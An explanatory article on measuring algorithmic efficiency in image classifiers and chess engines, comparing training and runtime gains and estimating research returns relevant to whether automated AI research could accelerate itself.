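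Operation counts are more reliable when the networks are alike. Dehghani and colleagues ran one transformer on pictures cut into patches of four different sizes. Operations fell 84-fold and time per picture fell 65-fold from the finest patches to the coarsest. They suggest that a single measure of efficiency is often enough within one family of models, but warn against using one measure to compare families. Operation counts also suit a record spanning many years better than timings do, because they don't depend on the tester's chip or how well the code is written for it.

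### Waiting for memory

Much of EfficientNet's slowness comes from the depthwise step. A chip has to fetch each layer's input from memory and write its output back, and this traffic depends on the size of the grid and the number of channels. Splitting a convolution into two steps removes most of the arithmetic but none of this traffic, and the chip now has to fetch and write twice.

The layer from the earlier example, with a 14 by 14 grid and 256 channels in and out, shows the effect. Each step moves about 100,000 numbers, which take up 201,000 bytes at 16 bits each. Lavin counts multiplications and additions separately, which doubles the operation counts. The table shows two hypothetical chips, one that can do 100 operations in the time it takes to move one byte and one that can do 200. Both can calculate and move data at the same time, so each step takes as long as whichever of the two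 tasks is slower. Times are in millions of units, where one unit is the time for one operation.

| Step | Operations (millions) | Operations per byte moved | Time at 100 operations per byte | Time at 200 operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 3 by 3 | 231 | 1,152 | 231 | 231 |
| Depthwise | 0.9 | 4.5 | 20 | 40 |
| Pointwise | 25.7 | 128 | 26 | 40 |

On the first chip, the separable layer takes 46 units of time and the standard one 231, a fivefold speed-up, although the separable layer needs 8.7 times fewer operations. Its depthwise step does 3% of the arithmetic but takes 44% of the time. On the second chip, memory speed limits both the depthwise and pointwise steps, and the speed-up is below threefold. Chipmakers have added special circuits for multiplying matrices, which raised the speed of arithmetic far more than the speed of memory, so the newer the chip, the less a separable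 convolution gains over a standard one if the program runs each layer separately.

A chip can also run below its peak speed because the work doesn't fit its circuits. Modern graphics chips multiply fixed-size blocks of numbers, and smaller blocks leave part of the circuit idle. In Lavin's small-scale tests, grouped convolutions with four channels per group gave the best accuracy for the number of operations. But he used eight, the smallest number that fitted the Nvidia instruction he wanted.

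Dehghani and colleagues compared a 48-layer transformer with a shallower, wider one that needed about the same number of operations. The deeper network looked clearly better for its operation count but lost that advantage when they measured speed, because a chip can compute the channels within a layer at the same time but must compute the layers one after another.

Many researchers responded by having their architecture searches score networks on measured time instead of operation count. EfficientNetV2-S, a later member of the family, is slightly more accurate than EfficientNet-B5 and ran 2.6 times faster in Lavin's test, even though it needs almost as many operations (8.4 billion against 9.6 billion). Other designers made their networks wider, which gives pointwise convolutions more arithmetic to do per byte fetched.

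Lavin instead rewrote the program that runs the network. His code handles a whole block of layers at once on a small tile of the picture, which keeps the intermediate results on the chip and out of main memory. On the kind of block EfficientNet uses, it ran 3 to 5.4 times faster than code from the standard PyTorch compiler. His ConvFirst network, designed for such code, classified pictures about four times as fast as ConvNeXt at equal accuracy.

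The comparison favours ConvFirst because Lavin ran the other networks with the standard compiler. He also hadn't written the new code for every layer, so he estimated the time for the rest. The results are for batches of 128 pictures, which is realistic for a server but not for a car camera that must process each picture as it arrives. Even so, the speed-up for EfficientNet's kind of block comes entirely from software and doesn't change the number of operations.

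### Cheaper operations

Operation counts don't reflect the savings from lower precision, for the same reason. A network can store its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, or in 8-bit integers as Stockfish does, usually with little loss of accuracy. The operation count stays the same, but the chip moves half or a quarter as many bytes. In the example above, the separable layer would take 1.75 times as long on the first chip with 32-bit numbers, even if the arithmetic were just as fast. Many chips also do more operations per second at lower precision.

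Hernandez and Brown note that their training figure leaves out gains from lower precision, better use of graphics chips and better low-level code. Their runtime figures leave out the same gains. The 18-fold and 10-fold gains therefore overstate the time saved when the newer network uses the chip poorly, and understate it when programmers have also made each operation faster.

Some techniques reduce the number of operations without saving time. Dehghani and colleagues cite a method that replaces one large matrix of weights with several smaller ones. This can cut a network's operations by 75% but make it run slower on a graphics chip, because the chip's software library works best with 3 by 3 convolutions and single large multiplications. Setting many weights to zero has a similar problem. In principle a program can skip those multiplications, but it must then find the remaining weights scattered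 through memory, which current chips do less efficiently than arithmetic.

### Energy per picture

Energy is what the owner of a phone or a data centre pays for, and Desislavov and colleagues estimated how much of it one classification takes. They collected operation counts and accuracies for networks released between 2012 and 2021. From the specifications of Nvidia chips over roughly the same years, they worked out how many operations a chip could do per joule, scaling down the advertised speeds of recent chips to something more realistic for these networks. They then divided each network's operations by the figure for the year of its release:

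energy per picture = operations per picture / operations per joule

Each year's most accurate network needed much more computing per picture over time. AlexNet took 1.42 billion operations, counting multiplications and additions separately. Meta Pseudo Labels, which reached 90.2% top-1 accuracy in 2021, took 1,040 billion, more than 700 times as many. Better chips offset part of this growth, but the energy the leading networks used per picture still rose exponentially.

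Across all the networks, the trend in energy use was almost flat while accuracy kept improving. Desislavov and colleagues attribute this to a cycle in which a record-setting network usually takes a huge amount of computing, and within a couple of years someone builds one with similar accuracy that takes far less. NASNet-A reached 82.7% in 2017 with 47.6 billion operations. EfficientNet-B4, from 2019, reaches 82.9% with about 9 billion by Lavin's count, about a fifth as many. Companies mostly adopt the more efficient networks, so the energy used for an ordinary classification can stay level even as record-setting networks use more.

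Desislavov and colleagues calculated the energy figures by applying the same operations per joule to every network released at a given time. This is a weakness, because in Lavin's results EfficientNet-B4 used a quarter as much of the chip's peak speed as ConvNeXt Tiny. A chip still draws power while it waits for memory, so the estimates probably understate the energy that EfficientNet and similar networks use. Desislavov and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, citing earlier work which found that operations and energy are closely related within one type of network and less closely across types. They expect the errors to matter little for trends that span several orders of magnitude. That is reasonable for the 700-fold rise at the frontier but less so for a fivefold saving between two particular networks.

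Direct measurements would settle the question, but few researchers publish them. Canziani and colleagues ran 14 ImageNet networks on a small Nvidia board and recorded time and power, and another group measured the energy that four networks used during training. Neither study covers the years after 2017, when the networks with the fewest operations began to use graphics chips inefficiently.

Less computing per picture doesn't guarantee lower total consumption. Desislavov and colleagues cite an estimate that running networks accounts for up to 90% of their computing costs. They calculate that one classification by the best networks of 2021 took nearly as much energy as the roughly 100 joules a human body uses in a second. One classification per person per second would still use only a small fraction of the 10,000 joules that an average American uses each second for electricity, transport and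 heating. But a self-driving car or a surveillance camera may run many classifications a second, and Desislavov and colleagues leave open how fast that number is growing.

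## Did runtime efficiency improve faster than training efficiency?

In the published figures, runtime efficiency improved slightly faster than training efficiency. The computing needed to run a classifier halved every 15 months at AlexNet's level of accuracy and every 13 months at ResNet-50's. For training, Hernandez and Brown give 16 and 17 months respectively. They concluded that the two kinds of efficiency "might improve at somewhat similar rates". Runtime's small lead is doubtful, because at AlexNet's level it disappears when both measurements cover the same years, and at ResNet-50's level most of it comes from a wrong date.

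### How Hernandez and Brown measured training

Hernandez and Brown trained 15 networks from public code, mostly the example programs that come with PyTorch. For each network, they counted the training compute up to the first epoch in which it matched or beat AlexNet's 79.1% top-5 accuracy. For a sixteenth network, EfficientNet-b0, they used figures from Mingxing Tan, one of its designers.

Training AlexNet took 90 epochs and 266 million billion operations. EfficientNet-b0, released in May 2019, matched its accuracy after 4 epochs and 6 million billion operations, 44 times fewer. Over the seven years between them, Moore's law (the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years) would have cut the cost of computation 11-fold.

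The 44-fold gain depends on when AlexNet's training stops. The target is AlexNet's accuracy at the end of its run, when a network learns slowly. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 epochs, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that stopping there would have made the gain 30-fold, or one doubling every 17 months.

The settings for the newer networks matter even more. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and AlexNet's designers cut it tenfold every 30 epochs. With this schedule, accuracy jumps right after a cut, so many of the newer networks passed AlexNet's level at exactly 31 epochs. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a gradual decline for every network except AlexNet. This change often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold. For EfficientNet-b0, Tan shortened the warm-up, an opening phase with a lower learning rate, from five epochs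 to one. The network needed only four epochs in total, so one more would have lowered the gain from 44-fold to 36-fold.

Other choices probably understate the gain. Every network except AlexNet was tuned for a higher final accuracy than AlexNet's. Some of the public copies were also worse than the originals. The copy of the full-width ShuffleNet got 64.6% of pictures right on its first guess, compared with the original's 67.6%, and a better copy might have reached the target sooner.

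### Fewer epochs or less work per picture

A network can save training compute by needing fewer epochs or by doing less work on each image. The table shows how Hernandez and Brown divide the savings between the two for each successive record holder for training efficiency, along with the epochs and operation counts they used.

| Network | Epochs to AlexNet's level | Operations per picture (billions) | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from fewer operations | Training gain |
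|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet (2017) | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet (2017) | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 4 | 0.39 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

Every epoch covers the same pictures, so a network's training gain from using fewer operations per picture is also its runtime gain over AlexNet. Training efficiency rose with every new record, but runtime efficiency went up and down. GoogLeNet took 4.3 times less computation to train than AlexNet but 2.6 times more to run. EfficientNet-b0 took 1.8 times less computation to train than ShuffleNet v2 but needed 2.8 times as many operations per picture. EfficientNet-b0's 44-fold gain in training efficiency over AlexNet amounts to about five and a half doublings, of which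 four and a half came from fewer epochs and one from fewer operations per picture.

Training and runtime efficiency can diverge because a large network reaches an easy accuracy target early in its training. ResNet-34 does twice as much computation per image as ResNet-18 but reached AlexNet's accuracy in 9 epochs instead of 15, so its total training compute was only a little higher. VGG-11 and a widened ResNet-50 needed only 12 and 7 epochs, but they did 10 and 15 times as much computation per image as AlexNet and used more training compute overall than AlexNet did.

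Shrinking a network can reduce its runtime compute more than its training compute. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50, they cut its operations per image about 3.4-fold but its training compute only 2.1-fold, so the smaller network must have needed about 1.6 times as many epochs.

*EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) reports that b0 reaches 93.3% top-5 accuracy after full training, so it passes AlexNet's 79.1% partway through. Stopping there produces a classifier that took very little compute to train. For running a classifier of that quality on millions of pictures, the half-width ShuffleNet is a better choice because it needs a tenth as many operations per picture as b0.

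Some inventions help mainly with training. Batch normalisation rescales the numbers that pass between layers so that the network learns in fewer steps. Hernandez and Brown cite a result in which it cut the operations needed to match the accuracy of Google's Inception network by a factor of 14. It barely changes the amount of arithmetic the finished network does per picture.

Other inventions improve both training and runtime efficiency. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet design, in which shortcut connections add a block's input to its output. The paper compared two 34-layer networks that each needed 3.6 billion operations per picture, and top-1 error was 28.5% without shortcuts and 25.0% with them. The shortcuts made a deep network easier to train and more accurate for the same runtime compute.

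### The same years for both

The published doubling times at AlexNet's level cover different periods, seven years for training and five for runtime. Training efficiency improved 44-fold in the 84 months from June 2012 to May 2019, the dates on OpenAI's public list. That is one doubling every 15.4 months, slightly faster than the published 16. The runtime figure for ShuffleNet is 14.6 months before rounding, so runtime efficiency leads by less than a month even before the periods are matched.

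When both records stop at ShuffleNet in July 2017, training is ahead, with a 21-fold gain over 61 months (one doubling every 13.9 months) compared with 18-fold for runtime. But this lead is no more solid than runtime's was. If AlexNet had stopped training after 62 epochs, the training gain would be about 14-fold, with a doubling time of 15.9 months, and runtime would be ahead again.

The 21-fold training gain and the 18-fold runtime gain also come from different versions of ShuffleNet. Hernandez and Brown trained the full-width version, which needs 140 million operations per picture, while the runtime gain comes from the half-width version, which needs 38 million. The full-width version takes only 5.5 times less computing to run than AlexNet.

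The half-width network's training gain is harder to establish. Zhang and colleagues trained their networks for 300,000 steps of 1,024 images, or 240 epochs. The half-width network's final accuracy is close to AlexNet's, so it needs most of that training to match AlexNet. Over 240 epochs, it uses only about 7.6 times less training compute than AlexNet. It could probably have matched AlexNet in fewer epochs, but it would have had to do so in about 87 to equal the full-width network's 21-fold gain.

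No single network had both gains. A developer who wanted to minimize training compute would have chosen a different ShuffleNet from one who wanted to minimize the compute used to classify each image, and each could expect to need roughly a twentieth of the compute that AlexNet did.

### ResNet-50 and a wrong date

Hernandez and Brown report a tenfold gain in both training and runtime efficiency at ResNet-50's performance level, with doubling times of 17 months for training and 13 months for runtime. The size of the gain therefore can't explain the difference in doubling times. A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings, which would take 56 months at the training rate and 43 months at the runtime rate.

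Kaiming He and colleagues submitted the ResNet paper on 10 December 2015, and the EfficientNet paper appeared just under 42 months later, on 28 May 2019. The published runtime figure fits these dates, but the training figure fits only an earlier start date. OpenAI's web page dates ResNet-50 to 10 January 2015, eleven months too early. *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, OpenAI's public repository behind the list, gives the same date next to a link to the December paper.

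The January date is almost certainly a data entry error. The same list gives January dates for three translation papers that came out in September 2014, September 2016 and June 2017. A tenfold gain implies a doubling time of about 16 months with the January date and 12.5 months with the December date. The wrong date accounts for over three of the four months between the two published figures. Neither the paper nor the repository explains the rest.

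The size of the training gain is also uncertain. The list gives training compute as 17 for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, in units of a trillion operations a second for one day. That is a 23-fold reduction, but the next column lists it as 10-fold. The other rows match their stated reductions to within rounding.

The formula from the paper's appendix suggests what happened. Hernandez and Brown report that b1 took 71 epochs to reach ResNet-50's accuracy, and Tan and Le count 0.70 billion operations per picture. With 1.28 million pictures per epoch, that is

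0.70 billion × 1.28 million × 71 = 64 million billion operations

or 0.74 in the list's units, very close to the 0.75 shown. But this leaves out the factor of 3 for the backward pass, which the AlexNet-level rows include. With that factor, b1's training compute is about 2.2.

The figure of 17 for ResNet-50 already seems to include the backward pass. It corresponds to about 99 epochs with the factor of 3 and nearly 300 without it, and Kaiming He and colleagues trained for at most 120 epochs (600,000 steps of 256 images). The two entries should therefore differ by a factor of about 7.7.

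The published tenfold gain may come from a separate calculation. If ResNet-50 trains for the full 120 epochs and each image takes the 4.1 billion operations that Tan and Le count, the gain is 9.9-fold. With Hernandez and Brown's 90-epoch recipe and their count of 3.86 billion, it is 7-fold. The paper's appendix contains no calculation at this level of accuracy, and the repository's analysis folder holds only a placeholder file, so outsiders can't tell which inputs the team used. A 7- to 10-fold gain is reasonable, but 23-fold looks like a mistake.

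The runtime gain at this level is better supported. Tan and Le give b0 a top-5 accuracy of 93.3% with 0.39 billion operations per picture, and ResNet-50 93.0% with 4.1 billion, which is a little more than a tenfold saving. But here, too, the training and runtime gains come from different networks. The training gain comes from b1, which needs only 5.5 to 6 times fewer operations per picture than ResNet-50. Hernandez and Brown don't say how many epochs b0 takes to reach ResNet-50's accuracy, but it would beat b1 on training compute if it took fewer than 127.

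The table puts the matched comparisons together, with doubling times in months.

| Comparison | Period | Training gain | Training doubling time | Runtime gain | Runtime doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ShuffleNet | 61 months | 21-fold | 13.9 | 18-fold | 14.6 |
| Same, if AlexNet trains for 62 epochs | 61 months | 14-fold | 15.9 | 18-fold | 14.6 |
| ResNet-50 to EfficientNet, published gains | 42 months | 10-fold | 12.5 | 10-fold | 12.5 |
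| Same, with b1's backward pass included | 42 months | 7.7-fold | 14.1 | 10-fold | 12.5 |

Depending on the row, training leads by less than a month, runtime leads by up to a month and a half, or the two tie. These differences are well within the method's error, because changing the learning-rate schedule alone could alter a training gain by a factor of two to four.

Counting operations also leaves out much of what a developer pays for. Hernandez and Brown cite DAWNBench, a contest in which the cost of training a classifier to ResNet-50's accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. That drop reflects better algorithms, faster chips, lower cloud prices and fuller use of each chip. EfficientNet uses graphics chips poorly, which shrinks its runtime gain in practice and should shrink its training gain too, because training runs the same layers. Ignoring this therefore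 distorts the comparison between the two gains less than it distorts either gain alone.

### A faster estimate for training

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated training efficiency without choosing a pair of networks. They collected 124 ImageNet classifiers from published papers, with each one's accuracy, release year, number of training pictures and estimated training compute. They left out copies of earlier networks, which they considered unreliable, and networks that developers had found by architecture search, such as EfficientNet. Then they fitted a curve to the rest:

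accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C stands for effective compute and D for effective data. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at the top, so accuracy suffers if either compute or data is short. Both C and D can rise with the year as well as with the amount used. For compute, the fit gave

C = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(training compute)

A year of better algorithms adds 0.159 to C, and doubling the training compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. Better algorithms therefore take 0.107 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, about eight months, to raise C as much as doubling the compute does. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the model to random resamples of the data, the doubling time averaged 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. They found no statistically significant improvement over time in how well networks used a given number of images.

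They offer two reasons why their halving time is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which older networks can reach with a modest increase in compute, so the saving from newer networks looks small. This can't explain much of the difference, because their model gives a halving time of 7.7 months even at 60% top-1 accuracy, which is close to AlexNet's level. Harder targets do shorten the halving time, to 6.7 months at 80% and 0.67 months at 88%.

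Their other reason is that modern copies of old networks benefit from better software libraries, which hides part of the progress. A better library can make operations run faster, but it doesn't change how many a network needs, so it can affect only the classifiers whose compute Erdil and Besiroglu estimated from how long the chips ran. A more likely cause is that their data describe full training runs as published, while Hernandez and Brown counted each network's compute only up to the epoch in which it reached the target.

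If training efficiency doubled every 8.95 months, it rose more than 110-fold in the 61 months from AlexNet to ShuffleNet, compared with an 18-fold gain in runtime efficiency. At the slow end of the interval, the training gain would be only about fivefold. The interval includes the runtime doubling times of 13 and 15 months, so the estimate is compatible with either kind of efficiency improving faster.

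The comparison also sets a trend fitted through 124 classifiers against the ratio between two chosen networks, and these measure different things. A fair test would fit the same curve to operations per picture.

Such a fit might give a fast rate for runtime too. For a fully trained network, training compute is operations per picture times 3 times the number of pictures it sees during training. Training compute at a given accuracy can therefore fall faster than operations per picture only if later networks see fewer pictures. AlexNet trained for 90 epochs, ResNet for up to 120 and ShuffleNet for 240. On these figures, longer training offset part of the saving per picture, and runtime efficiency would have improved at least as fast as training efficiency. Three networks are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that if the training estimate is faster, 15 and 13 months may be too slow for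 runtime as well.

### Why chess can't settle it

Chess has a longer record than image classification, but nearly all of it before 2020 concerns runtime compute. Engines with handwritten scoring rules had no training run to make more efficient. Hernandez and Brown cite chess as evidence that algorithms can improve about as fast as hardware, but the estimates they rely on convert ratings into doublings of computing per move and don't include training. The savings in runtime compute between old and new engines can therefore show how fast runtime efficiency improved, but not whether it improved faster than training efficiency.

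Programmers used test games both to tune their engines, which could count as a kind of training, and to decide which ideas to keep. The computing for those games belongs to research, which the 44-fold figure for classifiers also leaves out.

AlphaZero did have a training run, in 2017, but a single run gives no trend. The closest thing to one comes from Go. Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's previous Go program, with eight times less training compute about a year later. AlphaZero's whole run took 4.4 times less computing than its predecessor's, and it drew level after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

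4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 = 7.9

They caution that this progress came from one research group over a short time and may not be comparable with the work of a whole field. They give no corresponding runtime figure.

Stockfish has had a trained network since August 2020, so a comparison is possible in principle. But its developers have used increasing amounts of training data to make the engine stronger. To measure training efficiency, someone would have to find the least training with which today's methods match the 2020 network's playing strength at the same number of operations per move. Extra training can also replace search at runtime, as Jones found in Hex, so a test that held only playing strength fixed could attribute the gain to either training or runtime efficiency.

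## How much research effort did the gains take?

The computing needed for a fixed result halved every 13 to 19 months in image classification and in Stockfish after 2013. How long such a rate can last depends on how much research it took. Suppose efficiency doubled five times in six years. If the number of researchers stayed the same, a team of that size can probably keep making progress, but if it also doubled five times, progress will slow when the hiring stops.

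### The Jones law

Economists often describe this link with a formula that Charles Jones (not the Jones who studied Hex) proposed in 1995 to explain productivity growth. Erdil and colleagues apply it to software. If A is efficiency and I is the research input at a given moment, then

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more research happens at once, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find improvements as efficiency rises.

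Suppose efficiency grows at a steady rate g_A and research input at a steady rate g_I. The left side of the formula is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. I^λ grows at the rate λ × g_I while A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β × g_A, and the two have to cancel:

λ × g_I = β × g_A, so g_A / g_I = λ / β = r

The returns to research effort, r, is the ratio of the growth rate of efficiency to the growth rate of research input. If r is 2, research input that grows by 10% a year sustains efficiency growth of 20% a year. In steady growth, cumulative research grows at the same rate as yearly input, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles.

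The value of r matters most if progress supplies its own research input. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers a world in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling runtime efficiency lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers, so I is proportional to A, and the law becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls.

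Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with one AI researcher who writes a paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and if the number of papers keeps growing by half each time, each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months, so the pattern must break down before that.

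For a given r, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Each doubling therefore takes 19% longer than the last at an r of 0.8, roughly the published estimate for chess, and 18% less time at an r of 1.4, roughly the estimate for image classification.

The threshold of 1 applies to runtime efficiency when research depends only on thinking. If the stock of computers also grows, progress can speed up even if r is below 1.

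### The estimate for Stockfish

Erdil and colleagues had unusually good data for Stockfish, whose developers publish both their rating gains and their testing activity. They converted a gain of ΔE Elo points into an efficiency factor with the formula

efficiency factor = exp(ΔE / 142.987)

Doubling efficiency is therefore worth 142.987 × ln 2, or about 99 points. Stockfish 12 was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11, so it counts as 2.5 times as efficient.

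They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the shared system on which the developers try out proposed changes. They fitted a version of the Jones law with random noise to these daily figures and 255 measurements of efficiency. The noise had to allow for sudden jumps because the developers added a neural network in 2020.

The fit gave a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48. Doubling the number of tests thus makes progress about 31% faster, and doubling the engine's efficiency makes further progress about 28% slower for the same number of tests. Their ratio, r, is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.1. The best estimate is below the threshold, but the data don't rule out a value above it.

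The data suggest that testing made a difference. If the number of tests had no effect on progress, a fit this good would be unlikely (p = 0.004). The same kind of significance test, applied to the productivity of the whole United States economy, did not show that research input mattered (p = 0.13). Erdil and colleagues also fitted the law to the first 80% of the chess data and used it to predict the rest. The version with tests made the later data about 16 times as probable as the version without them.

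Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55% a year by the 23% annual growth in the number of tests gives an r of about 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value of 0.825. The division is valid only in steady growth, and Stockfish's growth does not seem to have been steady. At the fitted value, tests growing at 23% a year would sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. On this reading, the developers started with many easy improvements available, and progress should slow as they use them up.

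There is little sign of this slowdown so far. The sixfold saving from Stockfish 14 to Stockfish 17 amounts to one doubling every 15 months, as fast as the 55% a year in the fitted data. However, the number of tests may have grown faster in those years.

### How much the Stockfish estimate depends on Elo per doubling

The estimate of r depends directly on the 99 points per doubling. If a doubling is worth fewer points, the same rating gain represents more doublings of efficiency for the same number of tests, and r rises in proportion:

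r = 0.825 × 99 / (Elo per doubling)

Any value below about 82 puts r above 1. The customary 70 points gives 1.17.

hippke's comparison of Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 points the other way. By the formula, their 631-point gap in self-play is an 82-fold gain in eight years, or 55% a year, the same rate that Erdil and colleagues report. The 32-fold saving that hippke measured makes a doubling worth 126 points and r about 0.65.

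The 32-fold figure is better evidence because it needs no conversion from Elo, but it comes from very short games. In longer games, each doubling of compute adds fewer Elo points, which would raise the saving, but the Elo gap between the versions also shrinks, which would lower it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so the returns to research on Stockfish may be above 1 at one level of play and below 1 at another.

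### What Fishtest leaves out

Fishtest measures computing, not people. The number of tests can rise because someone lends the project more computers, even if the developers have no more ideas than before. If the number of active developers grew by less than 23% a year, returns per developer are higher than returns per test. An estimate based on tests also can't show what would happen if many more researchers shared a fixed amount of testing, which is closer to the case Epoch AI considers.

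Some of the effort behind Stockfish never appears as a test, including the shogi programmers' work on neural networks and the computing that Leela's volunteers paid for. Counting this effort would make research input grow faster and lower r.

The 2020 jump is also hard to model because a single event is little evidence of how often to expect another. Erdil and colleagues' fitted model can produce such jumps, but it rarely did so in their simulations. They chose the 80% cut-off so that the data used for fitting would include the jump. With an earlier cut-off, both versions of the law would have treated large jumps as nearly impossible, and the comparison would mostly have measured which version gave the jump a higher probability.

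Developers also probably run more tests when they see promising ideas, so a busy month on Fishtest could be a result of good prospects as well as a cause of progress. Economists usually deal with this problem by finding something that changes effort but has no other influence on progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable and didn't find a suitable one.

### Computer vision and other software

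For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate per field. They measured research input by the number of different people who had published papers on the subject, according to OpenAlex, a catalogue of research literature. Besides computer vision, they covered three fields:

- reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and efficiency means needing less practice
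- SAT solvers, which decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once
- linear programming, which finds the best plan under fixed limits.

The effort column below follows from their ratios of growth rates. The Stockfish interval is calculated from its standard error.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Research effort doubled every | r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 15 months | 3 years | 0.83 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
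| Computer vision | 9 months | 13 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 18 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 8 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Efficiency improved much faster in computer vision than in SAT solvers, but SAT solvers have the higher r because the number of people working on them grew so slowly. The doubling time for SAT solvers is the weakest figure in the table. Erdil and colleagues derived it from a paper's finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and from their own assumption that hardware doubled every two years.

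One growth rate can't determine both λ and β, so Erdil and colleagues started with a deliberately vague guess about each and updated it on the data. Before the update, their 90% interval for r was 0.03 to 37.5. The data narrowed it greatly, but with a single data point they couldn't test whether the law fits the field.

The figure for computer vision, usually quoted as 1.4, uses the nine-month doubling time that Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for training compute, so it doesn't directly measure runtime efficiency. Epoch AI notes this limitation of its own estimate, and adds that the figure for reinforcement learning concerns practice data and also doesn't match the model in which AI systems do the research.

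The same growth in authors gives a rough estimate for runtime efficiency, which doubled every 14.6 months at AlexNet's level and every 12.5 months at ResNet-50's. If research effort doubled every 13 months, r is 0.9 and 1.0 respectively, close to the threshold. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time for training efficiency gives 0.8. These estimates use the same kind of simple division that gave a wrong answer for Stockfish, and they compare gains over a few years with author growth averaged over ten.

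The count of authors is questionable too. Doubling every 13 months for ten years means that the number of people publishing on computer vision with deep learning grew nearly 600-fold. Few people used deep learning for computer vision in 2012, so this narrow count starts close to zero and grows very fast. A count of everyone working on computer vision would have grown more slowly and given a higher r. Neither count includes the computing that researchers used for experiments, which also grew fast.

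### Are such estimates good enough?

Anson Ho, who worked on these estimates with Erdil and Besiroglu, and the economist Parker Whitfill have since argued that evidence of this kind is too weak to settle whether AI research could speed itself up. One problem they see with the data is that a count of researchers in one field misses ideas that come from other fields, as when researchers used ResNet's shortcut connections in language models.

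They also think the Jones law is being extrapolated too far. Economists developed it for economies in which research input and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but automated research could increase input a thousandfold within a few years. The law also sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. It therefore implies that an infinite number of them would make infinite progress immediately, even though real researchers have to wait for their experiments to finish.

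Their most damaging objection is that research needs computing for experiments as well as people or AI systems to design them. Suppose research input is a product of the two, with computing raised to the power ε and labour to the power 1 − ε. If the computing stays fixed while AI systems supply more and more labour, only the labour part can grow, and the condition for accelerating progress becomes

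(1 − ε) × r > 1

Ho and Whitfill estimate ε at about two thirds, based on what AI companies spend on computing and staff. This divides every estimate of r by three, which lowers the vision estimate from 1.44 to about 0.5. If labour can replace experiments even less than the formula assumes, a fixed amount of computing would stop progress from accelerating whatever the value of r.

They propose experiments to replace some of this guesswork. One experiment would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how the budget affects the improvements they find. Another would check whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, since researchers who can rely on small runs need less computing. A third would separate gains due to better training data from those due to better algorithms. They acknowledge that testing at the largest scale takes as much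 computing as the leading companies use, and that experiments can't make up for a wrong model.

Forethought accepts that the estimates are rough but uses them as a starting point. It gives most weight to computer vision, which it considers closer to today's AI than chess is. Epoch AI trusts the Stockfish estimate most because it has the best data. The estimates they favor fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

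Forethought then adjusts the vision figure. Techniques applied after training multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, which efficiency figures mostly leave out, might raise it by another factor of two. With these adjustments, Forethought puts r at about 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because in the past researchers had more and more computing power for experiments, and each increase in scale brought new easy improvements.

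It gives several reasons for not lowering r further. Better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of computers can run more experiments. OpenAI also predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing, which suggests that small experiments can replace many large ones.

Forethought bases the form of the law on theory and on evidence from other industries. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and each new idea tends to improve a system by some percentage, which suggests that every doubling of cumulative research brings a similar number of doublings in efficiency. The costs of solar panels and transistors have followed a comparable pattern for decades, falling by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubled.

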